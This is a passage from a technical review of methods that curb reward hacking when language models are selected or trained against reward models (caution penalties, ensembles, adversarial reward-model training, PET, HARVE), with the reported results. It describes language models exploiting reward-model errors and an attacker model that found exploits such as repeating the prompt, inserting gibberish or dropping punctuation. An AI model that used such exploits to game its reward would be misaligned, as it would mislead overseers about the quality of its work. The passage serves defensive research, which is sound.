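With κ at 2.5% and C at 2, the limit is about 18% for any number of draws. The limit can't fall below κ, because the method can't recognise the unsafe answers that the filter missed. With Skywork, the method also returned unsafe answers slightly more often than plain best-of-N did, 8.7% of the time compared with 6.8%. Skywork's ranking favoured safe answers, so relying on it less made the system less safe.

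### Lowering the score of unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative, because it discourages every departure from typical answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong there. Their method, which they call caution, applies a separate penalty to each answer:

cautious score = reward-model score − λ × prediction error

The prediction error comes from a small extra network. A reward model converts an answer into a list of internal features before scoring it. The extra network learns to predict those features for typical answers, using the language model's own answers to GSM8K training questions. It tends to predict poorly for answers unlike those it trained on, so a large error suggests the answer is unfamiliar. The reward model and the language model stay unchanged, and λ can be adjusted at any time.

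This is similar to the ensemble's lower bound, but it uses prediction error instead of disagreement. Without retraining the extra network, the researchers tested the method on new GSM8K questions, on much harder maths problems from MATH-500, and on difficult reasoning tasks from other fields in BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
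|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Caution helped on all three sets. On GSM8K, accuracy fell 1.5 percentage points from its peak with caution and almost 8 points without it. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with caution as rising steadily with N, but the 1.5-point drop appears in their own figures.

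On the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer, the one with the smallest prediction error, worked best. All three methods are identical at N = 1, so a single answer to a BIG-Bench Hard question was right no more than about 17% of the time. Choosing the most familiar answer raised accuracy to 22%, while choosing the highest-scoring one lowered it to under 2%. The penalty still helped under a shift that made the reward model harmful, but its full benefit would have required a larger λ, and the method doesn't raise λ automatically.

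The researchers' examples suggest one reason familiarity helps. The reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers to one question was a long, wrong solution that did not use the required answer format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. In another case, the penalty moved a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th place to first. The penalty may work partly by detecting answers that don't follow the format, which would make it less useful in tasks where good answers vary more.

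The signal also depended on the design of the extra network. Training it to predict the features of a random network instead of the reward model's lowered accuracy at N = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9% at best. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but gave slightly worse results, apparently because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well.

### Changing the reward model instead

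Developers also use reward models to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model learns to produce high-scoring answers directly, so it can exploit the reward model's errors much as best-of-N does. Most remedies applied during training make the reward model harder to exploit.

Coste et al. (2023) and Eisenstein et al. (2023) studied ensembles of reward models, an early attempt at this. A developer can use an ensemble's lower bound to rank answers in best-of-N or as the reward in training. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) summarises this work as finding that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

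Their own measurements suggest a reason. They trained two reward models on the same preferences, with the data in a different order, and measured how the models' disagreement correlated with true quality, as judged by a larger reward model. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers, so disagreement barely predicted their quality, but −0.70 for answers designed to fool one of the two models. A penalty on disagreement can therefore catch extreme answers, but it mostly adds noise to the choice between ordinary ones.

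Bukharin and colleagues use disagreement between reward models to find training examples instead. They train a language model as an attacker and reward it highly for answers that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. The attacker found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks.

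The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Training was also more stable than with the ensemble's average or lower bound. Peak quality during training improved only a little, so the main benefit was protection against later decline.

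The Go experiments give reason for caution about the result after two rounds, because a newly trained attacker often found weaknesses that earlier ones had missed. This attack also can't find errors that both reward models share. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial answers made the trained language model worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting on examples that are too similar.

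In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested more kinds of attack, including swapped words, small typing errors and unrelated sentences inserted into an answer. Training against one kind often gave little protection against others. Combining training methods improved robustness and also reduced reward hacking when they used the reward model to train a language model. They warn that a reward model can look more robust than it is if the attacker has too few attempts.

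Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into the reward model without a separate attacker. In each round of their method, PET, the current reward model picks the best of 64 answers to each prompt. Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce this quantity:

average score of the picked answers − average score of a reference model's answers + β × error in predicting people's choices

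The first two terms lower the scores of the answers the reward model currently rates highest. The last term keeps the reward model consistent with the human preferences in the data. The result is similar to offline pessimism, and the guarantee is similarly limited to policies whose answers the preference data represent well.

Xu and colleagues tested PET by training a small language model to summarise text, with and without the usual KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of summaries that a larger language model preferred to human-written ones.

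| | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic reward model made the KL penalty unnecessary, but its best result was only 0.6 percentage points above the ordinary method's. It helped more with best-of-N, where it raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% with 64 draws. With 128 draws the gap was smaller, at 36.8% for the pessimistic model and 34.2% for the ordinary one. The ordinary model's win rate was still rising, so this test may not have reached the range where reward hacking is severe.

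*HARVE* (2026) describes a way to repair a reward model after training. The method uses a small set of paired good and hacked answers to find the internal features associated with reward hacking, then removes their influence on the score. It changes the model's weights without further training, and uses neither a worst case nor an estimate of uncertainty. Across eight reward models, it protected against reward hacking better than fine-tuning did, so a repair after training can work better than retraining, at least for kinds of hacking similar to its examples.

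### Costs and the missing comparison

None of these studies compares pessimistic selection with an adversarially trained reward model on the same language model with unfamiliar prompts. Xu and colleagues came closest, though on familiar prompts. They tried InferenceTimePessimism as a rival to PET, but could run it with only 64 draws, compared with 8,192 in its original tests. It did badly, and they left it out because the test was probably unfair. Bukharin and colleagues compared adversarial training with an ensemble's lower bound, but they applied both while training the language model.

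The costs also fall at different times.

| | Work in advance | Answers drawn per prompt in use |
|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune | true-quality scores for a sample of answers | the chosen N |
| InferenceTimePessimism | choosing β | up to 8,192 in the main tests |
| Caution | training a small network and choosing λ | up to 512 in the tests |
| Adversarially trained reward model | about three times the computation of standard training | one, after training the language model |
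| PET | fine-tuning the reward model on the best of 64 answers | one, after training the language model |

For a system that answers millions of prompts, drawing even 64 answers per prompt would soon use more compute than a single round of extra training. Selection uses less compute when the system is used only occasionally, or when developers expect to change the reward model often. If a system already uses best-of-N, adding a pessimism penalty takes relatively little extra compute, because calculating the penalty is about as much work as scoring the answer.

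Pessimism can also reject good answers because they are unusual. With the pessimistic reward model, Xu and colleagues' best language model had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference model, about ten times that of the version trained with the penalty. But its summaries were better, so a rule that kept it close to its original behaviour would have prevented the improvement.
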